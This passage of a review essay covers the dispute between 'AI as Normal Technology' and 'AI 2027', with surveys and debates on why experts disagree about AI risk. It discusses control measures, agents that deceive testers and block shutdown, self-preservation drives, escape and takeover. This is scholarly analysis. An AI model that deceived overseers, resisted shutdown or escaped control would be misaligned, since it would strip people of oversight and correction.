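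Scott Alexander, a co-author of the rival scenario *AI 2027*, objected that there is no reason evolution would have made people as good as possible at forecasting. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor replied that their claim was about how unpredictable some events are, not about biology. They think trained teams with good data are already close to the limit of how accurately such events can be forecast. Forecasting tournaments can test this claim, and if it is wrong, one of Narayanan and Kapoor's reasons for expecting people to keep power becomes weaker.

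Narayanan and Kapoor describe the risk argument as a chain in which greater capability leads to greater power, which leads to a loss of control. Many risk researchers doubt that anyone can prevent a very capable system from gaining power, so they try to make sure it will use that power well. Narayanan and Kapoor would instead keep the system from gaining that power.

*Many kinds of control.* Narayanan and Kapoor prefer to control AI with methods that engineers already use. An auditor can test a system before release, and a circuit breaker can stop it when a measurement leaves the safe range. Security engineers give each program access only to what its task requires. Designers can also make actions reversible, an idea from human-computer interaction. People often discuss only training a model to pursue the right goals and having a person approve every action. Narayanan and Kapoor think the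 first is unreliable and the second impractical, since a person who has to approve everything ends up approving actions without checking them. They expect a growing share of human work to consist of specifying what AI should do and supervising it.

They also expect markets to encourage this, because poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be profitable. Among self-driving car companies, the cautious Waymo did better than Cruise, which lost its license. They give social media as a counterexample. It is hard to prove that a recommendation algorithm caused a given harm, and companies have neglected safety without losing customers. Markets will therefore reward control mainly where customers or regulators can see the failures and trace them to a company.

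Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced AI acts against its users' intentions with disastrous results, a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could settle the question. Astronomers, for example, once gave an asteroid a 2 percent chance of hitting Earth, then ruled out a collision after further measurements. Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that a dangerous system would reach an important position. They argue that if a robot told to fetch paperclips as fast as possible stole them, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone let it run a factory.

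This works well against a system that misunderstands people, but less well against the agent in the shutdown calculation, which may understand them perfectly and has the same reason to pass their tests as to block their off switch. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as an engineering problem. They say testers can examine a system's internals and use other AI to look for deception, and that banks and power stations have their own defenses. They also expect agents trained to maximize one score over long periods to be more ineffective than dangerous in the real world. Their view that testers can stay ahead of the systems they test, and that people will therefore keep control, is a prediction.

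There is no record of similar events and no reliable model for estimating the probability of an AI catastrophe, so Narayanan and Kapoor refuse to base policy on such estimates. They want policies that help, or at least do no harm, even if their own assumptions are wrong. They therefore prioritize resilience over restriction. Resilience means preparation that limits the damage from a shock, whatever its source. For example, email filters stop a fraudulent message whether a person or an AI wrote it, while a model asked for a persuasive email lacks information about how the email will be used.

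The alternative to resilience is nonproliferation, which limits who can obtain powerful AI, for example through licenses or a ban on releasing model weights. "AI as Normal Technology" argues that this would fail because the knowledge is already widespread, and that it would leave society dependent on a few companies, so a flaw in one company's AI would affect everyone who relies on it. But the paper acknowledges that some resilience measures, such as encouraging open models, could make a superintelligence harder to control. On this one question, the right policy depends on which forecast is correct. The paper recommends pursuing such measures cautiously and being ready to change course.

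The guide goes further and says that the framework predicts slow change even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly. Whether a new model is disappointing or impressive should therefore not change anyone's mind about the framework. The disagreement with risk researchers is partly about what AI will be able to do, but more about how quickly ability turns into power.

### "AI 2027" and the automation of AI research

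Also in April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of the next few years. In it, a fictional American company called OpenBrain uses each generation of AI to build the next. In early 2026, AI assistants make its algorithmic progress 50 percent faster. In 2027, AI takes over the research, and progress becomes about fifty times as fast, limited by a shortage of computing power. Superintelligence arrives within months. In one ending, nobody corrects the AI systems' real goals in time, and the systems kill humanity. In the other, the company slows down and builds systems it can trust.

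Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, divides this outlook into three claims: AI will soon automate AI research, this will quickly produce superintelligence, and superintelligence will transform the world shortly afterward. A person can accept the first claim and reject the others. Lambert (2026), in *Lossy self-improvement*, argues that AI already helps improve AI but that this will not cause a sudden takeoff.

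In a July 2026 keynote to machine learning researchers, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan said that self-improving AI, humanlike AI, economically transformative AI and superintelligence are different things, and that none of them implies another. "Self-improvement" could mean software that tries thousands of small changes and keeps those that work, or replacing the creativity of hundreds of thousands of researchers worldwide. Even a superintelligence that designed a cancer drug would have to wait for clinical trials, which can take 10 to 15 years and require thousands of patients.

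*AI 2027* addresses this by having the American government waive many of the rules that slow deployment, for fear of losing an arms race with China, and by having robots build factories in special economic zones. Narayanan and Kapoor exclude military AI from their essay because it involves secret systems and needs its own analysis. Their forecast of slow diffusion is therefore least developed on military competition, which *AI 2027* relies on most to explain rapid deployment.

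In 2026 researchers began to measure how close AI is to the turning point. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports a test by the research group Epoch AI, in which AI agents tried to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had never seen. The agents spent thousands of dollars on experiments, and the best attempt achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain. Kapoor and Narayanan took part in a similar study, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), in which agents worked on the central questions of two unpublished papers. The papers' own authors graded the results and rejected them. One invention and two papers make a small sample, but both tests required the kind of judgment that AI has in 2027 in the scenario.

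Agents do better on shorter tasks with a clear result. OpenAI reported that agents completed 46 percent of two- to four-hour research tasks without help (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*). They succeeded at 79 percent of jobs monitoring a training run but failed at 75 percent of jobs writing the code that serves models to users.

The evaluation group METR tried to estimate the overall effect at Anthropic. According to *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026), METR found that the company's benchmark scores improved in one year as much as they would have in two at the earlier pace. METR attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI, with substantial uncertainty. Salvaggio points out that Anthropic commissioned the report, redacted the most useful evidence and was about to sell shares to the public. If the estimate is roughly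 right, the speedup is at least as large as the 50 percent that *AI 2027* described for early 2026, although the two figures measure different things. The tests of open-ended research, however, give little sign that AI can take over the research.

### What the two teams agree on

In July 2025, members of both teams attended a two-day workshop to look for strong disagreements about the near future, and were surprised to find none. In November they published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which the AI researcher Nicholas Carlini organized and first drafted. It defines "strong AGI" as AI that can learn, adapt, act on its own and coordinate at least as well as top humans, and do virtually everything people do faster and more cheaply.

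Both teams agree that AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI arrives. They also agree that strong AGI would not be one if companies developed and deployed it within ten years. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their view would then have failed or stopped being useful. Whether strong AGI will arrive that soon is therefore close to being a crux between the two teams.

Narayanan and Kapoor do not think anyone can build strong AGI in a laboratory, because AI would have to learn from long experience of the real world, which limits how fast it can develop. They expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. The *AI 2027* team thinks strong AGI will more likely than not arrive within a decade. At the time of the statement, Kokotajlo's median date was 2030, Larsen's 2033 and Lifland's 2035. These dates were two to four years later than their medians when they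 published the scenario. The two teams' forecasts differ because they disagree about how much AI can learn without real-world experience.

The two teams agree on safety more than their reputations suggest. The statement says that nobody has solved alignment, that every AI system should be treated as possibly misaligned, and that current AI should not control critical systems such as data centers or nuclear weapons. Both teams want independent audits, whistleblower protections and more technical expertise in government, and both think rapid AI progress in secret would be dangerous. They disagree about strong AGI. The *AI 2027* team considers alignment essential for it because the team expects other controls to fail as AI becomes superhuman.

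The teams agreed that before strong AGI, AI would mostly be a tool and "won't be capable of operating autonomously for long periods". For some kinds of work, this was out of date within six months. In May 2026, Google reported that a few dozen agents with specialized roles had written an operating system for $916.92. Kapoor and Narayanan, writing with three co-authors in their newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*, criticized the report. Google had said the job needed a single prompt, but the prompt was thousands of lines long, and the company released neither the code nor the logs. Even so, they counted it as part of the growing evidence that agents can do certain tasks for very long periods with little or no help.

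The teams also expected that AI would be unable to discover new science independently until at least early 2029. Narayanan said in the July keynote that AI was nowhere near making the surprising connections behind great scientific discoveries, though he allowed for counterexamples in narrow areas such as the Erdős problems, a collection of open questions in mathematics. AI systems have solved more famous mathematical problems since then. Whether the prediction has failed depends on what "independently" means, because people still chose the problems and in some cases guided the work. Computers can also check answers in mathematics, but they can't in the open-ended AI research where results have been weak.

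Their prediction that research would accelerate, "but not dramatically so", is hard to judge because it gives no threshold for "dramatic". If METR's figure is right, progress at one company has doubled. The teams' prediction that AI could match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028 is on track, as AI has already largely solved many that were hard in 2025. They also said that none of them would be very surprised if AI still could not reliably book a flight to Paris at the end of 2029, a claim that cannot be proved wrong yet.

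### Thompson's objection and later replies

In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), the journalist Derek Thompson calls the essay one of the wisest he has read about AI and finds that much of the evidence fits it. More than three years after the release of ChatGPT, economic growth in the United States was average and unemployment was below 5 percent. Employment and wages were rising even for radiologists, whose jobs had seemed vulnerable. But he writes that AI might improve itself into a much more powerful technology, whereas cars never turned themselves into fighter jets.

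He also worries about cyberattacks and biological weapons. In Kapoor and Narayanan's account, he argues that AI differs from earlier technologies because it develops dangerous abilities that even its makers do not foresee, and that this justifies extraordinary measures, including limits on what companies may release.

Kapoor and Narayanan replied that their argument about jobs is separate from their argument about misuse. They grant that attackers can use AI without the reorganization that companies must go through before it changes the economy. But they argue that the risk of misuse depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new capability. Software that finds security flaws on a scale no person can match has long been available for anyone to download, and defenders came to benefit from it more because they had better access to their own systems. They concede that attackers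 had the advantage for a time, when a 15-year-old could bring down major websites, and that schools, hospitals and power grids are now at real risk.

"AI as Normal Technology" objects to extraordinary measures because they restrict people who have done no harm, on the basis of dangers that have not yet appeared, and often bypass normal lawmaking. Nuclear nonproliferation worked as well as it did because bombs need enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no such bottleneck, and the paper estimates that freely available models are only months behind the best ones. If so, limits on release would delay wide access by a few months, and governments could extend that delay only by controlling what researchers publish.

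The concession about attackers also affects the argument about losing control, because an agent that escapes its operators does not have to wait for companies to reorganize either. Slow diffusion could still delay when people give agents enough access to do serious harm, but after that, Narayanan and Kapoor have to rely on control and resilience. They admit that governments have done little to build resilience. In May 2026 they wrote that even the measures both teams agree on, such as audits and transparency, had led to no concrete federal action in the United States. They blame this on the government being bad at ordinary policymaking, which is a reason to doubt that resilience will be built in time.

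Other critics object to the word "normal". Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn’t magic. It’s just weird* (2025) argues that AI is far more unknowable than electricity or the internet. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that AI's social effects are unpredictable but say the same of cars and social media. Audrey Watters, a critic of AI in education, rejects the label from the opposite side of the debate. In *Refusing "Normal Technology"* (2026), she contrasts the label with Narayanan and Kapoor's earlier book, *AI Snake Oil*, which attacked AI products that do not work.

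Narayanan and Kapoor have become more cautious about self-improving AI. In their September 2025 guide, they wrote that their thesis would hold even if AI began to improve itself. In his July 2026 keynote, Narayanan said the framework is correct "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", and he named self-improvement as a possible cause. In November, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) announced STABL, a research organization that will regularly test whether agents can do open-ended research, partly as an early warning. Narayanan and Kapoor still expect the speed of human and organizational change to limit AI's effects. But they now watch for the turning point in *AI 2027*, and they say elsewhere that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI reaches it.

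In his keynote, Narayanan also discusses a future in which people delegate almost everything to AI systems, which own companies and hire and fire people. Risk researchers usually ask whether such systems would be aligned. Narayanan says this future would be catastrophic for human dignity and democracy even if the systems were aligned, and that anyone who accepts it as inevitable and hopes for alignment is working against safety. He wants laws and politics to prevent it, and expects the fight to be hard. Someone who shares his values but expects competition between companies or countries to defeat such laws would still have reason to prepare for agents that nobody supervises.

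## Studies of why people disagree about AI risk

Different forecasts can lead Narayanan and a risk researcher who shares his values to disagree, but one example doesn't show how often people disagree because of forecasts, compared with values or beliefs about cause and effect. Researchers have tried to find out with a survey, an eight-week debate between people who disagreed, and an analysis of podcast interviews.

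### Tools, agents and the off switch

Experts' estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe, often called P(doom), range from almost zero for the AI researcher Yann LeCun to 99 percent for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) investigates this disagreement through a survey of 111 people who work in AI or study it at graduate level. Most of the people Field contacted had published at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. Field took nine common opinions from interviews with AI experts and asked respondents to rate each from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). In this survey, AGI meant AI that does scientific and technical research better than the best human scientists.

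Some of these opinions tended to go together. People who expected future AI to be a tool without goals of its own were more likely to think that catastrophic risks are overstated and that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly. Field calls this the "controllable tool" view. The opposing "uncontrollable agent" view is that advanced AI will develop drives for self-preservation and control, and that technical researchers should worry about catastrophe.

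The clusters group opinions rather than people. Field linked two opinions if their correlation was at least 0.25, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. At 0.25, one answer accounts for only about 6 percent of the variation in the other. Many respondents therefore probably hold opinions from both clusters.

The averages show more clearly where AI safety researchers differ from other academics:

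| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 1.70 |
| We can always turn off AIs if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 1.64 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 1.32 |
| Existing machine learning methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 1.17 |
| Some AIs may have a welfare that we should care about | 4.29 | 3.29 | 1.00 |
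| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 0.76 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 0.52 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 0.36 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 0.15 |

The two groups differ most on whether the risks are overstated, but this explains little, because thinking that they are is almost the same as being a skeptic. Among the possible reasons for skepticism, the groups differ most on whether people can always turn AI off. They differ much less on whether AI will be a tool, even though one of the two views is named after that idea. Academics lean slightly toward expecting AI to have self-preservation drives, but are close to neutral on whether people can always turn it off. In terms of the five expectations, the two groups differ more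 about continued human control than about whether AI will have goals.

Timing also matters, but the statement about it combines a forecast with a judgment, because two people who both expect AGI in 2060 can disagree about whether that is too far away to worry about.

Field emailed 1,090 people, and about 10 percent responded. Safety researchers made up 9.3 percent of the respondents, or about ten people, but probably only seven of them rated these statements, because all their averages are exact multiples of one-seventh. Chance could easily shift the average of seven people by 0.4 points, so the gap on tools may not be real. The gap on the off switch is probably too large to be due to chance. Most of the safety researchers also came from a single fellowship program in Cambridge and may have learned their views from one another.

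Field suggests that skeptics may not know the research on AI safety well enough to reject it. Sixty-three percent of respondents had never heard of instrumental convergence (Omohundro's idea that AI systems with different goals would tend to share subgoals) or knew only the name. Among those who knew about scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI that is more capable than people), 15 percent agreed that people can always turn AI off, compared with 41 percent of the others. But people who already worry about AI are also more likely to read about such methods.

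The survey included a small experiment on this point. Each participant read one of four texts, such as an excerpt by the AI researcher Stuart Russell on the dangers of misaligned AI or a WIRED article that did not mention catastrophe. Opinions barely changed with any of the texts. A short excerpt may not be enough to change anyone's mind.

### Eight weeks of debate

In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues gave people much more time. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out what evidence would change their minds. The journal *Risk Analysis* published a version of the study in 2025 as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*.

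In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the 11 skeptics had all put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 below 1 percent. Nine were superforecasters (people with outstanding records in predicting world events), and two were experts in a relevant field. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew AI well. The organizers expected each of them to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10 percent. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the study, recommended some of the concerned participants.

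An existential catastrophe meant extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or a world economy smaller than $1 trillion a year. The estimates therefore don't measure the risk of losing control to AI, because a takeover that left billions of people living under AI would not count.

| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
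|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. Three of the six attributed this to how governments and the public had reacted to recent AI advances rather than to the skeptics' arguments.

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the disagreement:

1. The groups did not understand each other's arguments.
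2. They expected different things to happen by 2030.
3. They expected different things in the longer run.
4. They disagreed about matters that go beyond AI.

The researchers found moderate evidence that the disagreement was not due to a lack of understanding. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31. Participants met in video calls, debated online and, by the end, could summarize the other side's best arguments well, though some still felt that the other side had misunderstood them. The evidence also counts against Field's suggestion that skeptics lack knowledge, at least for skeptics willing to study for the equivalent of two working weeks.

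Researchers in other fields often keep their beliefs after taking part in adversarial collaborations. According to *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34 percent of scholars who had taken part in one said their beliefs had changed, 24 percent said they had not, and 41 percent said it was complicated.

### What the answer to a question is worth

To test the second explanation, participants and organizers proposed about 250 possible cruxes, and the participants made forecasts on the most promising ones. They spent about ten minutes on each of 33 questions and about an hour on each of four. For each question, they estimated how likely an event was and how likely an existential catastrophe would be if it happened. The organizers then calculated how likely each person should consider a catastrophe if the event did not happen.

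Rosenberg and colleagues scored each question in two ways. The *value of information* is how much one person can expect to change their estimate on learning the answer. Suppose a concerned participant puts the chance of catastrophe at 25 percent and the chance of some event at 20 percent. If the event happens, her estimate falls to 6.2 percent. If it doesn't, her estimate rises to 29.7 percent. Weighted by their chances, the two possible estimates average out to the one she started with:

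0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7 = 25

This is the law of total probability. If she expected the answer to make her less worried on average, she should be less worried already.

The answer to this question would be worth about 5 percent as much to her as knowing for certain whether AI will cause a catastrophe. A question can therefore score 5 percent even if its answer might cut someone's estimate of the risk to a quarter of what it was. The median concerned participant's best question scored about 5 percent, and the median skeptic's scored nearly 10 percent.

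The *value of discrimination* is how much the answer can be expected to reduce the disagreement between two people. On this measure, the best question was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can do three things outside a controlled setting: find effective ways to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being turned off. It was the best question for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a skeptic and a concerned participant. The study gives the numbers for a typical pair, under the invented names Blake and Yael:

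| | Blake (skeptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that METR reaches this conclusion | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Chance of catastrophe, current estimate | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Chance of catastrophe if METR reaches it | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Chance of catastrophe if METR does not | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

Rosenberg and colleagues combine Blake's 15 percent and Yael's 31.5 percent into a single probability of about 22 percent. The expected gap is then 0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2, or about 21.7 points, one point less than now. On the study's logarithmic scale, the disagreement shrinks by 5.35 percent. Blake's estimate hardly changes whether or not METR finds anything, and nearly all of the reduction comes from the case in which METR finds nothing and Yael worries less.

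### Why agreeing about an event rules out expected convergence

The expected gap shrinks only because Blake and Yael disagree about how likely METR's finding is. Suppose they both gave it the same probability, *q*. Let *Y* be Yael's current estimate of the risk, *Y*₁ her estimate if the finding comes and *Y*₀ her estimate if it doesn't, and let *B*, *B*₁ and *B*₀ be the same for Blake. By the law of total probability:

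*Y* = *q* × *Y*₁ + (1 − *q*) × *Y*₀

*B* = *q* × *B*₁ + (1 − *q*) × *B*₀

Subtracting one line from the other gives the current gap:

*Y* − *B* = *q* × (*Y*₁ − *B*₁) + (1 − *q*) × (*Y*₀ − *B*₀)

The expected gap cannot be smaller than the current gap. If Yael remains the more worried of the two whatever happens, the right-hand side is also the expected gap, so the two gaps are equal. If one outcome would make Blake the more worried, the difference for that outcome is negative and partly cancels the other in the current gap. The expected gap counts both differences as positive, so it is larger.

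For example, suppose two people put the risk at 20 and 2 percent, and both give some event a 50 percent chance. If it happens, they will raise their estimates to 30 and 3 percent, and if it doesn't, they will lower them to 10 and 1 percent. The gap will be either 27 points or 9, which averages 18, the same as now. They may well end up closer together, but neither can expect the gap to shrink on average.

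The same is true of Yael if she uses her own probability of 31.5 percent, which gives an expected gap of 22.7 points, the same as today. Blake's 15 percent gives an expected gap of 20.9 points, so he expects the next few years to reassure her, but she does not.

The 5 percent figure therefore estimates how much one piece of news will narrow the gap, not how much of the gap comes from different forecasts. Two people could disagree entirely because of their forecasts for 2060 and still find no question about 2030 whose answer would bring them closer. Rosenberg and colleagues also asked about only one event at a time, so several events together might narrow the gap more.

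### Similar forecasts of capability, different estimates of risk

A more direct test is to have both groups assume the same future and see whether their risk estimates move closer. If METR found the three dangerous abilities, the median concerned participant would put the risk at 25 percent and the median skeptic at 1 percent. The skeptic's estimate would be ten times as high as before, but the gap would narrow only from about 25 points to 24.

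The result is even clearer for economic growth. The median concerned participant saw a 43 percent chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15 percent in some year before 2070, and the median skeptic saw a 2 percent chance. No skeptic's estimate was higher than any concerned participant's. But when participants assumed that such growth would happen, the median probability of catastrophe was 26 percent among the concerned and 0.5 percent among the skeptics, about as far apart as before. Ten of the 22 participants thought such growth would mean more risk, eight thought less, and four saw no difference. Some of those who saw less risk argued that the economy could grow this fast only if people had learned to control very powerful AI.

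The two groups made almost the same forecast about AI capability. The median skeptic gave a 90 percent chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people at cognitive work in more than 95 percent of economically relevant areas, and the median concerned participant gave 88 percent. Differences in this forecast therefore explain very little of the disagreement about catastrophe among these 22 people.

The concerned participants and the skeptics disagreed about what would happen after powerful AI was developed. The median concerned participant expected that in 2045 AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The median skeptic expected this in 2450, and three skeptics said it would never happen. Skeptics argued that many important tasks would still need people, robots would develop more slowly than software, and society might decide against using powerful AI widely. The median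 skeptic gave a 20 percent chance that powerful AI would exist by 2100 but not be widely used, compared with 4 percent for the median concerned participant. Narayanan and Kapoor give similar reasons for expecting AI to be adopted slowly.

The groups also disagreed about an AI's goals. Skeptics accepted that an AI could have a goal that leads it to kill everyone, but saw this as one possibility among a great many. Concerned participants thought most goals could lead an AI to do this, because people would compete with it for resources or threaten its plans.

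The third explanation, different long-term expectations, has more support than the second. The organizers asked about a wider set of bad outcomes that included extinction, the loss of half the human population, and very low human well-being. Over the next thousand years, the medians were 40 percent for the concerned group and 30 percent for the skeptics. They differed mainly about when:

| Period | Concerned | Skeptics |
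|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |

Many skeptics therefore do not consider AI safe. One called even a 1 percent risk high. A skeptic and a concerned participant could support the same research into preventing these outcomes and disagree only about how urgent it is.

### Whom each side trusts

The most informative question for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. For the concerned group, it was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would halve their estimates of the risk by 2030. For skeptics, it was whether superforecasters would become much more worried. The median skeptic would not change their estimate if the alignment researchers halved theirs.

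News about whether the alignment researchers had become less worried would probably widen the gap between the two groups' estimates of AI risk. "Riley", a concerned participant, would lower an estimate of 30 percent to 15 percent if the researchers became less worried, and raise it to about 34 percent if they didn't. "Claire", a skeptic, would stay at one in a billion either way. Both think the researchers are unlikely to become less worried, so Riley's estimate would most likely rise while Claire's stayed the same.

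Rosenberg and colleagues see this as a sign of the fourth explanation, that the disagreement goes beyond AI. Skeptics distrusted long theoretical arguments and expected the world to change slowly, as it usually has. The concerned group gave theory more weight and pointed out that many large animals died out after humans arrived. Both groups agreed that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. Skeptics thought it was that AI would end a species that has survived for hundreds of thousands of years, while the concerned group thought it was that people would survive alongside something smarter than themselves.

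It is hard to settle the argument by demonstrating AI's abilities. Six questions had no value for the median member of either group. One was whether AI would write published academic reviews and best-selling apps by itself, and another was whether at least four peer-reviewed studies would show AI systems adopting the subgoals that instrumental convergence predicts. Some participants thought such studies would be easy to produce, and one thought everything depended on who judged them. The skeptics wanted to see dangerous behavior in the real world, such as an AI influencing an election on its own initiative.

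The study has limits besides its size. The organizers chose participants because they disagreed, so the size of the gap does not measure how divided AI researchers are in general. Most skeptics were professional or amateur forecasters, and most concerned participants were AI researchers, so training may explain some of the apparent difference in worldview.

People may also be bad at predicting how they will react to news. Participants considered a future in which AI kills people in two separate events, with more deaths in the second. After ten minutes' thought, the median concerned participant said this would raise their estimate of the risk to 37 percent. After an hour's thought, the median was 17 percent, lower than the group's original estimate. Concerned participants also often predicted that new policies would hardly affect their estimates, but three of them lowered their estimates during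 the study because governments or the public had begun to take AI risk seriously.

### Arguments on a podcast

Koçak and colleagues studied arguments that people had already made in public, rather than asking them what would change their minds. They used 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast, a long-form interview show, from April 2018 to March 2026. Two language models, DeepSeek and Claude, separately extracted each guest's conclusions about AI and the premises behind them. A third model, GPT-4.1, compared the two versions and produced the final one. The models also added premises that a guest's argument needed but left unstated.

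The researchers then paired every optimistic argument about existential risk with every pessimistic one by a different guest. The conclusions contradicted each other in 7,526 of the 9,182 pairs. For these, the researchers used the models to look for premises that could not both be true, sort them into the five types, from facts to value judgments, and pick out the root disagreements.

LeCun and Yampolskiy, who gave such different estimates of P(doom), are one of the pairs. Both treat human extinction as unacceptable, and they agree about what AI can do now. The analysis finds three root disagreements between them:

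- *Forecast:* whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up.
- *Causal claim:* whether many good AI systems could make a catastrophic failure recoverable.
- *Fact:* whether the historical pattern of people finding countermeasures to new technology applies to a risk that leaves no second chance.

Four other disagreements between them all follow from the one about gradual improvement.

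A simple count of disagreements would be misleading, because guests state some kinds of premises far more often than others. Suppose two arguments contain ten premises in total, of which four are facts and one is a forecast. If every premise were equally likely to cause a disagreement, 40 percent of the disagreements would concern facts and 10 percent forecasts. Koçak and colleagues use these shares as the base rate and check which kinds of premises cause more disagreement than their number would predict. For existential risk, they found:

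| Type of premise | Share of premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Causal claims | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Present facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Value judgments | 16.6% | 11.1% |

Definitions make up the rest. Forecasts cause more than twice as many root disagreements as would be expected from their number, and facts cause about half as many. None of the four differences in the table is likely to be due to chance. Forecasts matter even more in arguments about jobs, where they make up 18.9 percent of the premises and 47.8 percent of the root disagreements.

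This supports the claim that expectations divide people more strongly if causal claims count as expectations. Forecasts alone account for about a quarter of the root disagreements about existential risk, and forecasts and causal claims together account for about two-thirds. The two are hard to separate, because a guest can state the same belief as a forecast ("people will lose control of AI") or as a causal claim ("AI that is smarter than its supervisors escapes their control").

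The two sides also tend to argue about different expectations. Ten guests made one of the optimists' main arguments, that there is no credible path to superintelligence in the near future. Another is Nielsen's argument that AI will lack dangerous drives because people, not evolution, design it. The pessimists' main argument, made by 12 guests, is that a misaligned superintelligence would pursue goals that leave no place for people. Optimists who say superintelligence is far off have not answered the pessimists' claim about what it would do.

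Speakers often leave their values unstated, so an analysis of transcripts could miss conflicts between them. Koçak and colleagues reply that their method recovers unstated premises, which make up 42.5 percent of the value judgments they found. But a model inferring a missing value may produce one that hardly anybody disputes, such as "human extinction is bad", and miss what the speaker cares about most. Two people checked 200 of the extracted arguments, found nothing invented and had reservations about four.

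The five types of premises also leave out which experts people trust. Guests rarely say that superforecasters are better judges of risk than alignment researchers, but Rosenberg and colleagues found that such judgments matter a great deal. The arguments people make on a podcast may also differ from the ones that convinced them, and one host chose the guests.

The results are different for the effect of AI on human relationships, a topic closer to human-centered AI. Eugenia Kuyda, who founded the companion app Replika, argues that talking to AI can make people less lonely. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman objects that real human contact is better, but he does not dispute her measurements. Their disagreement is about what makes a relationship valuable, so no forecast or experiment could settle it.

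Across arguments about relationships, value judgments made up 33.4 percent of the disagreements but 25.6 percent of the premises. Definitions, such as what counts as a genuine connection, also made up a larger share of the disagreements than of the premises, while forecasts did not. However, this part of the study included only 36 optimistic and 29 pessimistic conclusions. The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference in value judgments runs from -4.8 to 20.6 percentage points, so the pattern could be due to chance.

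### The missing group

None of the three studies sampled human-centered AI researchers as a group. Field surveyed mainly machine learning researchers, Koçak and colleagues studied podcast guests, and most of the skeptics in the eight-week debate were forecasters. No published study appears to have surveyed researchers in human-centered AI and in AI risk with the same questions. The closest is the survey of AI safety and ethics researchers by Bo and colleagues.

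The skeptics in the debate do not represent human-centered AI researchers well. The median skeptic was 90 percent sure that AI would outperform people at most cognitive work by 2100, while Shneiderman and the scholars Xu cites expect less of machines. Expectations about capability could therefore divide human-centered AI from AI risk research more than they divided the participants in the debate. But human-centered researchers often study subjects like companionship, where values and definitions may matter more than forecasts.

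A survey could test both possibilities. Researchers from each field would state their five expectations and name the project they would fund first. They would then read a detailed description of one system, such as the overnight medication agent that Luis expects, and choose again, assuming that it will arrive in three years. Expectations would explain much of the divide only if the two fields' choices became much more similar.

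## Forecasts that separate capability from consequences, and how forecasts have fared

Economists have already answered a survey of this kind, though it was about growth and jobs. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked people to forecast the American economy, then to forecast it again under three assumptions about how good AI will be in 2030. Comparing the answers separates how capable people expect AI to be from what they think capable AI would change.

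### Slow, moderate and rapid progress

The final sample had 69 economists, 27 people from AI companies, 25 policy researchers, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. They answered between October 2025 and February 2026, and took about eight hours on average. All of them read the same three descriptions of AI at the end of 2030:

- *Slow:* AI is a capable assistant. It writes literature reviews as well as a good PhD student, can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day, and can unload the dishwasher in some homes.
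- *Moderate:* AI is an effective collaborator. It can do almost all freelance programming jobs that take five days, robots wash dishes as fast as people, and robotaxis can drive anywhere a person can.
- *Rapid:* AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks. It finishes years of research in months or days and writes books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize, and robots can help in any home or factory.

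Karger and colleagues told participants that the scenarios describe what AI can do, and that regulation, social norms or technical problems might delay its use. An ability counted only if AI could use it as cheaply and reliably as people do.

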